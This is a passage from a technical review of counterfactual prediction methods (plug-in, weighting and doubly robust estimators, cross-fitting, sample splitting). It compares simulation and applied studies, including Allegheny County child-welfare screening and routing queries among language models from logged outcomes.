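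*Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (Kim, 2025) targets the best prediction rule within a family that the analyst specifies in advance, such as logistic scores with a dozen coefficients, rather than an arbitrary function $\nu$. The analyst can also constrain the rule. For example, a county could require that predicted risk never falls as the number of earlier referrals rises, or that average scores for two groups differ by no more than a set amount. The method uses doubly robust corrections to estimate the expected loss of each candidate rule and any constraints that depend on the population.

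Estimating a fixed number of coefficients is easier than estimating a whole function, and it allows standard statistical inference. But the accuracy of the estimate is limited by how closely the chosen family of functions can approximate the true one. A logistic form keeps predictions in range, but a weighted sum of basis functions does not unless the analyst adds constraints. The theory also treats the strength of any penalty as fixed beforehand, whereas most analysts would choose it from the data.

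Kim's framework also covers less drastic changes than screening out every call, such as multiplying each case's odds of a decision by a factor $\delta$. In the example, doubling the odds of a screen-out would raise its probability from 0.8 to 0.89 for mild calls and from 0.2 to 0.33 for grave ones. Letting $\delta$ grow without limit leads back to $Y^a$ and the positivity assumption. A finite $\delta$ does not need that assumption, because a call that the law requires the county to investigate keeps a screen-out probability of zero.

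## Sample splitting and cross-fitting in learning the model

The doubly robust correction works only if the residuals $Y - \hat\mu$ show how wrong $\hat\mu$ is. If $\hat\mu$ was trained on the same outcomes, the residuals are too small. A fully grown decision tree can even fit its training outcomes exactly when no two calls have the same transcript. Every residual is then zero, so the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate equals the plug-in estimate.

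In the running example, suppose the propensities are right and $\hat\mu$ reproduces the outcomes of the 500 screened-out families it was trained on. On calls outside the training data, its predictions correctly average 0.2 for mild allegations, but they average 0.5 for grave ones when the true rate is 0.6. If the county uses the same 1,000 families for both stages, the screened-out families contribute their 140 actual referrals and the investigated ones contribute $100 \times 0.2 + 400 \times 0.5 = 220$ predicted referrals. The residuals are all zero, so nothing corrects the predictions and the estimate is 0.36. On 1,000 new families, the same $\hat\mu$ leaves an average residual of 0.1 for the 100 screened-out grave calls. Each of these calls counts five times, so the correction adds 0.05 to the plug-in's 0.35 and gives the right answer, 0.40.

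Milder overfitting distorts the estimate proportionally less. If a family's own outcome has weight $w$ in its prediction, the estimate with reused data is $0.40 - 0.04w$, which is 0.38 when $w = 0.5$.

An overfitted propensity model causes the same failure. If $\hat\pi$ equals 1 for every family that the county screened out, their pseudo-outcome is $Y$, and the estimate is again 0.36. Weighting alone would give $140/1000 = 0.14$.

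### What independence buys

The bias formula in the previous section treated $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ as fixed functions, which is justified when they are trained on separate cases. Among new cases with the same $V$ and $Z$ that received $a$, the average of $Y - \hat\mu$ is $\mu - \hat\mu$. This step fails for cases used to train $\hat\mu$, because $\hat\mu$ depends on their outcomes.

Fisher and Fisher (2023), in *Three-way Cross-Fitting and Pseudo-Outcome Regression for Estimation of Conditional Effects*, illustrate the problem with a simpler task, estimating how much outcomes vary around their regression function $m(X) = E[Y \mid X]$. The mean squared residual misses the true value by

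$$E[(Y-\hat m)^2] - E[(Y-m)^2] = -2E[(Y-m)(\hat m-m)] + E[(\hat m-m)^2].$$

The first term on the right is zero on new data but negative on reused data, because $\hat m$ has partly fitted the noise in the reused values of $Y$. The outcomes therefore look less variable than they are.

Independence also lets Kennedy prove an error bound without knowing how the first-stage method works, whereas earlier results without splitting mostly applied to particular estimators. Sandqvist (2026), in *A doubly robust learner for regression and inference with right-censored outcomes*, extends the approach to outcomes that are missing because observation stopped early. Sandqvist also notes that when the nuisance estimates converge fast enough and the final regression is a linear smoother, analysts can treat the pseudo-outcomes as ordinary data and use the standard errors from existing software.

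The alternative to splitting is to limit the complexity of the nuisance estimators. Statisticians usually do this with a Donsker condition, which restricts the estimator to a set of functions small enough that sample averages are close to population averages for all of them at once. Many parametric models satisfy this condition, but it is much harder to verify for boosted trees whose depth and number were chosen from the data.

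*Model-Agnostic Bounds for Augmented Inverse Probability Weighted Estimators' Wald-Confidence Interval Coverage* (Qiu, 2025) derives upper bounds on how far a confidence interval's coverage can be from its nominal level, for average effects in randomized trials. The bounds are similar with and without cross-fitting when the function classes are simple, but when they are very rich, the bound without cross-fitting shrinks only about as fast as the square root of the outcome model's error. Qiu's simulations suggest that the bounds are too pessimistic.

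The weight $w$ helps explain which estimators can do without a split. With group averages, the outcome of a screened-out grave call has a weight of 1/100 in its own prediction, so reusing the data would add a bias of at most 0.0004. If $w$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, this bias becomes negligible compared with the sampling error. Averaging many models, each trained on a random subsample of $m$ of the $n$ available cases, also limits $w$. Each case appears in only a fraction $m/n$ of the models, so $w$ is at most $m/n$ even if each model fits its own subsample exactly. With subsamples of 50 from the 500 screened-out families, $w$ is at most 0.1. But models trained on 50 families are cruder, which leaves a larger error to correct.

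### The two-part and three-part schemes

For the doubly robust method with a single split, the county divides the cases at random into three parts. It fits $\hat\mu$ on the first part and $\hat\pi$ on the second. It then uses both functions to compute $\hat\psi$ for the cases in the third part, and runs the final regression on those cases.

The final regression sees only a third of the cases. Cross-fitting makes up for this by rotating the parts and averaging the resulting models. The plug-in method has no propensity to estimate, so it needs only two parts. Coston and colleagues propose these assignments:

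| Method and round | Fits $\hat\mu$ | Fits $\hat\pi$ | Fits the final regression on $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, round 1 | Part 1 | – | Part 2 |
| Plug-in, round 2 | Part 2 | – | Part 1 |
| Doubly robust, round 1 | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 |
| Doubly robust, round 2 | Part 3 | Part 1 | Part 2 |
| Doubly robust, round 3 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 1 |

To score a new family, the county computes the prediction of each round's final model from $V$ and takes the average.

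### Why the two nuisance estimates get separate parts

To avoid the overfitting in the opening example, it is enough to separate the final regression from the first stage. The county could fit both $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\pi$ on one part, and the bias would still be an average product of their errors. The third part is there for the last step in the proof of Theorem 3.1. For a given training sample, let $\hat e_\pi$ and $\hat e_\mu$ be the mean squared errors of the two estimates among cases with predictors $v$. The bound on the squared bias contains their product, and averaging it over possible training samples gives

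$$E[\hat e_\pi\, \hat e_\mu] = E[\hat e_\pi]\,E[\hat e_\mu] + \mathrm{Cov}(\hat e_\pi, \hat e_\mu).$$

If the two estimates come from separate parts of the data, their errors have zero covariance, so the mean of the product of the errors equals the product of their means. If they come from the same data, one unlucky sample can make both errors large. Suppose both errors are 0.02 in the same half of all samples and zero in the rest. The product of the means is 0.0001, but the mean of the product is 0.0002.

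Kennedy says the DR-Learner uses the extra split only to get this convenient form. A bound that holds with high probability, rather than on average, does not require the extra split.

In some problems, however, three-way splitting removes a bias. Building on work by Whitney Newey and James Robins, Fisher and Fisher explain this with the average covariance from the previous section. Its standard estimator multiplies the residuals from a decision regression by those from an outcome regression. If both regressions use the same training cases, they fit some of the same chance fluctuations, even when the residuals come from new cases.

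This bias is easy to calculate when there are $k$ kinds of case and both regressions are averages within each kind. Let $c$ be the true covariance, the same for every kind, and $n$ the number of training cases. Reusing all the data gives about $c(1 - k/n)$ on average, because the residuals are too small. Splitting the data in two gives about $c(1 + k/n)$, because the errors of the two regressions are correlated. Splitting it in three gives $c$ on average. With 50 kinds of case and 1,000 training cases, reusing the data gives an estimate 5% too low and splitting it in two gives one 5% too high, so an ordinary two-way split reverses the bias without reducing it.

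The gain is less clear for $\nu$. In the running example, the errors in the group averages have mean zero whatever the estimated propensity is, so a third part removes no bias. Fisher and Fisher study functions of a subset of the confounders, as under runtime confounding, and find that three-way splitting can still improve the convergence rate, but by less than for a single average. Newey and Robins also combined three-way splitting with undersmoothing, which means fitting nuisance functions more flexibly than is best for prediction. Undersmoothing reduces their systematic errors but adds noise, which does less harm if it is independent between the two functions. An agency that tunes its nuisance models for prediction, as most would, may gain little from the third part.

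### Averaging fold models or pooling pseudo-outcomes

Coston et al. and Kennedy both average the final models. The alternative is to compute each case's pseudo-outcome from nuisance models trained on other parts of the data, pool the pseudo-outcomes, and run one final regression. The two procedures give the same number if the final regression is a plain average and the parts are equally large, but they can differ otherwise.

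Sandqvist derives the large-sample behavior of averaging for linear smoothers. If the typical error of the final regression shrinks like $n^{-\alpha}$, averaging over $K$ parts multiplies the bias by $K^{\alpha}$ and the variance by $K^{2\alpha-1}$, compared with one oracle regression on all the cases. The bias grows because each model is fitted to fewer cases and therefore needs more smoothing, and averaging does not cancel an error that all the models share.

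For the county with two predictors, $\alpha = 1/3$. With three parts, the averaged model's bias is 1.44 times the oracle's and its variance is 0.69 times the oracle's. If each model smooths by the amount that minimises its own expected squared error, squared bias makes up a third of the oracle's error and variance makes up the rest. The averaged model's expected squared error is then about 16% larger than the oracle's. With ten parts and each final model fitted on a tenth of the cases, it is about 86% larger. Smoothing less within each part would reduce this excess error, but standard cross-validation within a part would not select that lower amount of smoothing.

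Pooling should avoid the penalty. Sandqvist conjectures that the pooled estimator has the same large-sample distribution as the full-data oracle, but doesn't prove it. This is hard to prove because the pooled regression is no longer independent of the nuisance estimates, since every case also helped to train the models used for other cases. Still, no case's outcome enters its own $\hat\mu$, so the failure in the opening example does not recur.

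Pooling also produces a single model, which matters to an agency that wants a readable score. Averaging three sparse linear models gives a linear model that uses every predictor any of them kept, and averaging three small decision trees generally does not give a small tree. Pooling therefore looks like the better choice for most applications with five or ten parts, despite the gap in the theory.

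### What splitting costs

Splitting the sample makes the training sets smaller. In the example, each of the three parts has about 333 families. About 167 of these were screened out, and only about 33 of those had a grave allegation. By chance, one part could easily have only 28 such families. Assigning families to parts at random within each combination of decision and allegation would make these counts nearly equal across parts.

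The harm from training on less data depends on how fast the nuisance estimates converge. For the county with eight confounders, the squared error of each nuisance estimate shrinks like $n^{-1/3}$. Training on a third of the data makes each squared error 1.44 times as large and their product about twice as large. With ten parts, nine of which train both nuisance models, the product grows by only about 7%. This favors using more parts, provided the final regression pools the pseudo-outcomes.

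Coston and colleagues acknowledge that analysts may be reluctant to give up training data. They used the full training set for both stages in their own simulations, so the conditions of their theorem did not hold there.

The result also depends on the random split, so two analysts with the same records and code but different random seeds will get different risk scores. A common remedy is to repeat the whole procedure with several splits and take the mean or median prediction for each $v$. If a fifth of the variance comes from the split and the rest from the sample, averaging ten repetitions removes about 18% of the total variance. The median protects better against an occasional split that gives an absurd prediction. Qiu mentions two 2024 simulation studies of this randomness in causal estimates from machine learning, one by Ashley Naimi and colleagues and one by Lindsey Schader and colleagues.

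Computation is a smaller obstacle. Each round of the doubly robust method fits three models, so a full rotation of three rounds fits nine, compared with four for the plug-in. In Coston and colleagues' child-welfare application, each first-stage regression took 15 seconds on a laptop and each final one took four and a half minutes, so three rounds would take about 15 minutes. Pooling would need only one final regression. Repeating the procedure or tuning the models elaborately multiplies these times.

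### Simulations with and without cross-fitting

Most of the recent evidence concerns average effects. Ellul, Vansteelandt and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Causal Machine Learning Methods and Use of Cross-Fitting* (2025). They simulated 2,000 datasets for each of 20 scenarios modelled on an Australian birth cohort, with 14 or 87 confounders and between 200 and 2,000 infants. They estimated average effects with two doubly robust methods, without cross-fitting and with two, five or ten folds. Augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW) averages the pseudo-outcomes from the previous section, while targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) adjusts the outcome regression.

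Cross-fitting made little difference to the bias, but it generally made the estimated standard errors more accurate and brought the coverage of 95% confidence intervals closer to 95%. The number of folds mattered less. With 87 confounders, however, the standard errors of the cross-fitted estimates became less accurate as the sample grew, and coverage fell.

Cross-fitting also made AIPW unstable in 2 to 12 datasets per scenario, which Ellul and colleagues left out of their main comparisons. In one scenario with 1,000 infants, leaving out two datasets reduced the relative error of the estimated standard errors from 87.5% to 4.5%. The main results therefore make cross-fitted AIPW look somewhat better than it was. AIPW was also unstable in the real cohort of 252 infants. With all 87 confounders, the more flexible set of learning methods and ten folds, it estimated the effect of early inflammation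 on arterial stiffness at $-3.7$ standard deviations, with an interval from $-17.2$ to 9.8. Two and five folds gave plausible estimates, and TMLE was more stable than AIPW. A likely reason for the instability is that a flexible model can make extreme predictions for held-out cases, which it rarely does for cases it was trained on.

Qiu simulated randomized trials with 100, 200 or 400 participants and three, five or seven covariates, running each scenario 800 times. The outcome depended on the covariates in a deliberately complicated way. With a flexible outcome model and no cross-fitting, the confidence intervals covered the true effect far less often than they should have. With 20-fold cross-fitting, coverage was close to 95%, particularly with at least 200 participants. A simpler set of outcome models had good coverage with or without cross-fitting, but gave less precise estimates.

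All of Qiu's estimates were roughly unbiased, but the overfitted ones had standard errors that were much too small because the reused residuals were too small. This is consistent with the bias in the opening example. In a trial that assigns treatment by coin toss, the treated participants resemble the whole sample, so if a model's errors average out among them, they also tend to average out overall. In the county's records, the screened-out families differ from the rest, so reusing data may do more harm in observational records than these trials suggest.

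There is less evidence on estimating a whole function. Sandqvist simulated the time people spend ill as a function of one predictor, with 500 samples at each of four sizes from 1,000 to 30,000. Two-fold cross-fitted pseudo-outcomes performed much like those computed from the true nuisance functions, and with 5,000 or more cases, their confidence intervals had nearly the same coverage. But every pseudo-outcome method in that study used cross-fitting, and Coston and colleagues used none in their simulations, so neither study measures the effect of cross-fitting.

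Cross-fitting seems worthwhile when the first stage uses flexible methods, mainly because it guards against residuals that are too small. It probably makes little difference when the first stage is a logistic regression with few terms, fitted to tens of thousands of records.

### Tuning inside folds and keeping related cases together

A split protects the final regression only if the first stage doesn't use the held-out outcomes, even to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty or the depth of a tree. If the county chooses these by cross-validation on all its records before splitting the data, some information about the held-out outcomes leaks into the first stage. Choosing between two penalties this way leaks little, but selecting 30 of 1,000 variables by their correlation with the outcome can leak a lot, as can replacing a category, such as the type of allegation, with its average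 outcome.

The remedy is to repeat the whole tuning procedure within each training part. Ellul and colleagues combined several learning methods with Super Learner, which weights the methods by their cross-validated performance, and used ten-fold cross-validation within it. With ten outer folds as well, each candidate method has to be fitted eleven times per outer round, ten times for the inner folds and once on the full training part, for a total of about 110 fits for each nuisance function.

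In Sandqvist's simulation, the first stage of a plug-in estimator was tuned to estimate the nuisance functions well. This made the plug-in too smooth for estimating the final curve, and its average error hardly improved beyond 5,000 cases. The doubly robust estimator used the same type of first-stage estimates and did much better. The final regression needs its own tuning, which the county can do by cross-validation on the pseudo-outcomes.

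Random splitting also assumes that cases are independent, but child-welfare records are not. One call often concerns several siblings, who share a history, an allegation and usually an outcome. If one sibling is in the part that trains $\hat\mu$ and another is in the part that fits the final regression, a flexible model can nearly reproduce the second child's outcome from the first child's record, and the overfitting from the opening example returns. Coston and colleagues had records of over 30,000 calls about more than 70,000 children, and used a graph-partitioning method to keep siblings together when dividing the records into training and test sets. Siblings also need to stay together when the training set is split into parts for fitting $\hat\mu$ and the final regression.

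Repeated calls are another problem when the outcome is a new referral. A family that is referred again within six months has a second record, and the history on that record includes the first call. A model trained on the second record could therefore learn the outcome of the first. Keeping all of a family's calls in the same part of the split prevents this, but leaves fewer independent units than records.

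## Experiments that compare the methods

The error bounds in earlier sections leave out constants, so we can't use them to tell which method will do best on a given dataset. Experiments can help, but nobody knows the true $\nu$ in real records, so most comparisons use simulated data, where the researchers choose $\nu$.

### Simulations with 500 covariates

Coston and colleagues simulated runtime confounding directly. In their basic design, each case has 400 predictors in $V$ and 100 further variables in $Z$, all independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The potential outcome is

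$$Y^a = \sum_{i=1}^{25} V_i + \sum_{i=1}^{k_z} Z_i + \text{noise},$$

so $\nu$ is the sum of the first 25 predictors. The number of hidden variables that matter, $k_z$, ranges from 0 to 45. The same variables lower the chance of receiving $a$:

$$\pi(V,Z) = 1 - \sigma\left(\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{25} V_i + \sum_{i=1}^{k_z} Z_i}{\sqrt{25 + k_z}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Cases with high outcomes are therefore less likely to receive $a$, much as screeners are less likely to screen out families they are worried about. Overlap is good, because about 95% of the propensities lie between 0.12 and 0.88.

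Each of the 300 runs generated 2,000 cases, half for training and half for testing. The error was the average squared difference between a model's predictions and $\nu$ on the test cases. Coston and colleagues compared treatment-conditional regression, the plug-in method and the doubly robust method. They used the lasso for every regression in one set of runs and random forests in another.

With the lasso, the doubly robust method had the lowest error whenever there was hidden confounding. Treatment-conditional regression did well when $k_z$ was small and got worse as $k_z$ grew. Another set of runs fixed $k_z$ at 20 and the total number of covariates at 500, and varied the number of predictors in $V$. The doubly robust method did best for every size of $V$. Treatment-conditional regression also did well when $V$ had few predictors, since it fit a function of only those variables. The plug-in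 benefited less from a small $V$ because its first stage still used all 500 covariates.

We calculate that confounding gives treatment-conditional regression an average squared bias of about 0.2 when $k_z = 5$, 2 when $k_z = 20$ and 6 when $k_z = 45$, compared with a variance of 25 for $\nu$. Most of the bias is a constant shift, and with $k_z = 20$ the method underestimates outcomes by about 1.4 on average. The method is also handicapped by learning from only the 500 or so training cases that received $a$ and by having to treat all the variation due to $Z$ as noise.

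The methods ranked differently with random forests. The forests' errors were much higher than the lasso's and rose only slightly with more confounding. Treatment-conditional regression did best when there was little confounding and about as well as the doubly robust method when there was a lot. With few predictors in $V$, it clearly beat both two-stage methods. Coston and colleagues attribute this to the forests' estimation error outweighing the confounding bias. This is plausible, because a sum of 25 equally important linear effects is hard for a forest to fit, since it has to approximate each line with steps. If a model is far from $\nu$, removing a squared bias of 2 makes little difference, and the extra stage can add more error than it removes.

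A conference reviewer of the paper by Coston and colleagues found the forest result odd. Estimation error should shrink as the sample grows, the reviewer noted, while the confounding bias stays, and the reviewer regretted that no experiment tested this. The forest result therefore applies to 1,000 training cases and may well reverse with 100,000.

The same reviewer called treatment-conditional regression a straw man and expected imputing $Z$ at the time of use to be closer to standard practice. Adding a prediction of $Z$ as an input would have left the bias unchanged. But training $\hat\mu$ on the real $Z$ and substituting its predicted value at the time of use would have been a serious competitor here, because the simulated $\mu$ is linear, which is one of the special cases where this shortcut estimates the right quantity.

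In other runs, each $Z_i$ was correlated with the matching $V_i$. A stronger positive correlation reduced the lasso's error for all three methods, partly because $V$ then contained more of the information in $Z$, which left less confounding. The doubly robust method did best as long as some confounding remained, and tied with treatment-conditional regression when the correlation was perfect.

Coston and colleagues also checked how the errors varied with risk, using the lasso with $k_z = 20$. Treatment-conditional regression underestimated risk at every level of predicted risk. The doubly robust model was the best calibrated, but it and the plug-in both underestimated the higher risks. All three methods made their largest errors on the riskiest cases, the ones a screener most needs to recognize. Coston and colleagues leave the cause to future work. The lasso's penalty probably contributes,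 since it pulls predictions towards the average.

These experiments used neither sample splitting nor a weighting method, so they don't show whether cross-fitting helps or how weighting compares with the other methods. The doubly robust method did well even though the experiments didn't meet the conditions of its theorem, but this may not carry over to the many flexible methods that are more prone to overfitting than the lasso.

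### When the final model is too simple

An agency may insist on a simple final score even if the true $\nu$ is more complicated. Coston and colleagues simulated this with 200 normally distributed predictors and their squares. The target $\nu$ depends on 12 of the predictors and their squares, and 20 hidden variables also affect the outcome. In the misspecified version, the final model could use only the unsquared predictors, while the first-stage models could use everything. These runs used the lasso and a sample size of 3,000.

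| Method | Correct final model | Final model without squares | Same, minus the unavoidable 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment-conditional regression | 16.64 | 35.52 | 11.52 |
| Plug-in | 12.32 | 32.09 | 8.09 |
| Doubly robust | 11.10 | 31.33 | 7.33 |

The last column is not in the paper but follows from its design. The square of a standard normal variable has variance 2, so a formula that leaves out 12 independent squares has a squared error of at least $12 \times 2 = 24$, however much data there is. After subtracting this unavoidable error, the doubly robust method's advantage over treatment-conditional regression under misspecification is 36%, close to its 33% advantage without misspecification. The raw figures show an advantage of only 12% under misspecification because they include the unavoidable error for both methods.

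When the final model was correct, the plug-in's error was only 11% higher than the doubly robust method's, a smaller gap than expected from the theory. In the sparse example from the plug-in section, which has nearly the same numbers of relevant variables, the first-stage term in the plug-in's bound was 3.3 times the oracle term. In this design, most of the improvement came from replacing treatment-conditional regression with the plug-in, and the doubly robust correction added a little more.

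### Child-welfare calls in Allegheny County

Coston and colleagues then tried the three methods on records of over 30,000 calls to the Allegheny County hotline. The decision $a$ is "screen in", the opposite of the decision in the running example, and the outcome is whether the county would offer services to the family after an investigation. $V$ is the county's administrative history, and $Z$ consists of race and the allegations in the call. Each call has more than 1,000 recorded features.

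They used random forests in the first stage for flexibility and the lasso in the second for a readable score. They trained on 27,000 children and tested on 50,000, making the test set unusually large so that they could measure the errors more precisely. They also trained a fourth model to predict the screeners' decision instead of the outcome, and gave it both $V$ and $Z$.

| Model | Estimated error | 95% interval |
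|---|---|---|
| Treatment-conditional regression | 0.290 | 0.287 to 0.293 |
| Plug-in | 0.249 | 0.246 to 0.251 |
| Doubly robust | 0.248 | 0.245 to 0.250 |
| Trained to copy the screeners' decision | 0.321 | 0.314 to 0.327 |

These are mean squared errors against $Y^a$, estimated for all test cases with the doubly robust procedure described in the next section. The section after that covers what such intervals mean.

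Both two-stage methods clearly beat treatment-conditional regression. The difference of about 0.04 is large for a yes-or-no outcome. If the plug-in predictions were exactly right, the treatment-conditional predictions would typically be off by about 20 percentage points, since $\sqrt{0.041} \approx 0.20$.

The difference in performance between the plug-in and doubly robust methods is negligible. The theory predicts this when $V$ contains nearly all the variables, as it does here.

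The plug-in and doubly robust models have only slightly lower squared error than a tool that gives every family a probability of 0.5, and treatment-conditional regression does worse than that tool. The tool's squared error would be exactly 0.25, because it would miss each outcome by 0.5. The models' scores may still rank families usefully, which squared error doesn't measure well. Even so, the study gives much stronger evidence that leaving $Z$ out of training does harm than that the corrected models predict well.

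The model that copied the screeners had the largest error despite having more inputs than the others. Coston and colleagues call this unsurprising and conclude that a tool meant to predict an outcome should be trained on that outcome. Part of the error may come from a difference in scale. If screeners investigate half of all calls but a third of investigated families would be offered services, a model of the decision will give predictions that are too high on average, even if it ranks families perfectly.

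### Experiments that include weighting

To compare weighting with the other methods, we have to look at experiments with slightly different targets. In an illustration by Kennedy, the propensity and the outcome regression both depend on a single covariate. The propensity is 0.1 on one side of zero and 0.9 on the other, and the outcome regression is jagged. The treatment has no effect, so the true regressions with and without it are identical. The plug-in estimates each regression separately and subtracts one from the other. Each estimated curve is inaccurate on the side where its own group has few cases. The treated curve is too smooth there and the untreated curve is too jagged, so the difference between them is a complicated curve instead of zero.

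Weighting and the doubly robust method both used the known propensity. Over 500 simulations, weighting reduced the plug-in's squared bias by a factor of about 10, and the doubly robust method reduced it by a factor of about 100. The doubly robust method also had nearly 20 times less variance than weighting. That factor depends on how large the outcomes are compared with their noise, and it was only 2 in the running example.

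The plug-in's failure doesn't apply to predictions under one decision, because they don't require subtracting one regression from another. The comparison between the two pseudo-outcomes is more relevant, since both have the right conditional mean for either target and differ mainly in their noise.

Kennedy also varied the quality of the propensity estimate, using 2,000 cases. The doubly robust method's error approached the oracle's as the propensity estimate improved, which is consistent with the product of errors in the theory. A further experiment used the lasso with 500 covariates, 50 of which affected the treatment and the outcome. The doubly robust method came closer to the oracle than the plug-in did, and its relative performance seemed to improve between 200 and 2,000 cases. Kennedy reported the median error over 100 runs because the errors were highly skewed, so the comparison describes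 a typical run and is less informative about how badly each method can fail.

Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat (2026) compared all four methods under runtime confounding in *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings*. They estimated the whole distribution of $Y^a$ given $V$, not only its mean, which matters when one group of cases does well under a decision and another does badly. Their simulated cases have ten covariates, five of them in $V$. The propensity is 0.9 if the first covariate is between 0 and 2 and the sixth, which is hidden at the time of use, is at least 1.5. Otherwise it is 0.1. About a fifth of cases have a propensity of 0.9.

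This comparison did use sample splitting, with half of the data for the nuisance functions and the other half for the final regression. It covered sample sizes from 100 to 10,000, with ten runs at each size, and included kernel ridge regression and two kinds of neural network.

When both nuisance models were suitable, the doubly robust method had a lower error than treatment-conditional regression at every sample size. The gap persisted at the largest sizes, a pattern the reviewer of Coston and colleagues had wanted tested. The plug-in and weighting methods mostly had errors close to that of the doubly robust method, but weighting did worse with the neural networks and the plug-in did slightly worse with ridge regression.

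Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat then misspecified one nuisance model at a time. They first replaced the random forest for the propensity with a logistic regression, which can't represent a rule that depends on a range of values. With the neural networks, the weighted estimates then improved more slowly with sample size than the plug-in and doubly robust ones. Next, they left the sixth covariate out of the outcome regression, so the plug-in failed to adjust for the hidden confounder, just as treatment-conditional regression does. The plug-in's error stopped converging to zero, while the errors of the weighted and doubly robust methods still converged. In every scenario, the doubly robust method matched the better of the other two.

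This demonstrates double robustness fairly cleanly, but under conditions where the method should look best, because no scenario had both nuisance models wrong and the true propensity never fell below 0.1. As the running example showed, a doubly robust estimate can be worse than the plug-in when the outcome regression is somewhat wrong and the estimated propensity is far too low.

Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat also tested the method on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. The "decision" was whether an image had been cleaned of noise, and brighter images were more likely to be clean. The task was to find the most typical clean image of each digit, with the digit as $V$ and brightness as $Z$. Treatment-conditional regression picked the right digits but with strokes that were too bold, because the clean images it was trained on tended to be bright. The doubly robust choices looked similar to those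 of an oracle with access to every clean image. The results are pictures without error figures, so they don't measure the size of the bias.

None of these comparisons included methods that first adjust the outcome regression. Vansteelandt and Morzywołek report that one such method, their i-learner, outperformed existing methods in simulations and on intensive-care data, even for outcomes with no natural limits.

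### Choosing a language model from logged choices

Companies that offer several language models can save money by sending each query to a model that suits it. Their logs record how the chosen model did but not how the others would have done. In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) treated the choice of model as the decision in a counterfactual prediction problem. The outcome, which they call utility, is the accuracy of the answer minus $\lambda$ times its cost, where $\lambda$ is the weight the user puts on cost.

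The experiments used two benchmarks in which every model had answered every prompt. SPROUT has 44,241 prompts and 13 models, and RouterBench has 35,712 prompts and 11 models. Each simulated log kept one model's answer per prompt, chosen at random but favoring the more accurate models, and hid the other answers from the learning methods. Each method's choices could then be checked against the true results, which is impossible with real logs. The procedure was repeated ten times.

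Two of the methods correspond closely to ones in earlier sections. Plain regression fits a separate outcome regression for each language model and picks the model with the highest prediction. The other method computes doubly robust scores for every prompt and model, regresses them on the prompt, and picks a model the same way. Both used neural networks. The table gives the average utility (higher is better) at $\lambda = 1000$, the highest weight on cost, for two ways of turning a prompt into numbers, BERT and a small Llama model.

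| Benchmark and prompt encoding | No adjustment | Plain regression | Doubly robust scores | Plain regression, nearest neighbors | All answers known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPROUT, BERT | 38.97 | 54.33 | 54.56 | 56.99 | 58.83 |
| SPROUT, Llama | 27.99 | 54.10 | 55.61 | 56.89 | 56.22 |
| RouterBench, BERT | 46.19 | 50.18 | 49.43 | 50.08 | 52.42 |
| RouterBench, Llama | 43.10 | 46.73 | 47.68 | 49.54 | 51.47 |

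Plain regression and regression on doubly robust scores were nearly tied, and their order depended on the dataset. They were also close on SPROUT with BERT when cost was ignored ($\lambda = 0$), reaching 83.34 and 83.54, compared with 85.99 for a network trained on all the answers. The choice of regression algorithm often mattered more. On RouterBench with the Llama encoding and $\lambda = 0$, replacing the neural network with nearest neighbors raised the utility of plain regression from 69.30 to 75.04, while switching to doubly robust scores raised it only to 70.02.

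The near-tie is not surprising, because the methods had the same description of the prompt in training and in use. There was therefore no runtime confounding, and no $Z$ to average over. Tsiourvas and colleagues also clipped the doubly robust scores at the 5th and 95th percentiles. On SPROUT, each model answered about one logged prompt in 13, so only about 8% of its scores contained a correction. These would tend to be the most extreme scores, so clipping the outer 10% probably removed much of the correction.

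The simulated log also breaks the exchangeability assumption, because the chance of picking a model depended on its actual accuracy on that prompt, which the encoding captures only partly. A model was roughly two and a half times as likely to be picked if its answer would be correct as if it would be wrong. Every model therefore looked more accurate in the log than it was, and neither method could correct for this. But the inflation was similar across models, so their order may have changed little. This could explain why, in every row of the table, plain regression still came within five points of the network trained on all the answers.

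The column without adjustment is harder to interpret. Its method predicts accuracy and cost separately and ignores how the logged models were chosen. Tsiourvas and colleagues attribute its poor results to selection bias. But plain regression doesn't use propensities either, and it did 16 points better at $\lambda = 0$ on SPROUT with BERT, so something other than a propensity correction must account for that gap.

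The paper's own method uses the doubly robust scores to train the routing rule directly to minimize the loss from choosing the wrong model, without predicting outcomes. Its main version beat both neural regressions on SPROUT, with a utility of 84.97 at $\lambda = 0$ using BERT. On RouterBench with BERT and $\lambda = 1000$, its utility was 47.64, lower than both. The method learns a policy and does not estimate $\nu$, so it is useful only when the tool makes the choice itself.

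### Which method did best

The table lists the best method each study tried. Only Kennedy's experiment and those of Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat included weighting. The routing rows compare only methods that predict outcomes.

| Conditions | Best method | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, 1,000 training cases, any hidden confounding | Doubly robust | Coston and colleagues |
| Random forests, 1,000 training cases, little confounding | Treatment-conditional regression | Coston and colleagues |
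| Random forests, 1,000 training cases, much confounding | Treatment-conditional regression and doubly robust, about equal | Coston and colleagues |
| Final model simpler than $\nu$ | Doubly robust, with the plug-in close behind | Coston and colleagues |
| Allegheny County calls, most variables in $V$ | Plug-in and doubly robust, about equal | Coston and colleagues |
| Known propensity, jagged outcomes, no treatment effect | Doubly robust | Kennedy |
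| Whole distributions, both nuisance models suitable | Doubly robust, with the plug-in or weighting often about equal | Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat |
| Whole distributions, wrong propensity model, neural networks | Plug-in and doubly robust | Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat |
| Whole distributions, wrong outcome regression | Weighting and doubly robust | Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat |
| Language-model routing with neural networks, same inputs in training and use | Plain regression and doubly robust scores, about equal | Tsiourvas and colleagues |
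| Language-model routing, any regression algorithm | Plain regression with nearest neighbors, in most settings | Tsiourvas and colleagues |

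## Estimating a model's prediction error under the decision

In the Allegheny County experiment, treatment-conditional regression had an estimated error of 0.290 and the two-stage methods had about 0.25. Unlike in the running example, the decision was "screen in", and the models predicted whether the county would offer a family services after an investigation. The records contain that outcome only for investigated families, so Coston and colleagues had to estimate the average squared error over all the test cases instead of calculating it directly.

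The quantity they wanted is the counterfactual error, which is a fixed model's expected loss if every case received decision $a$. With squared loss it is

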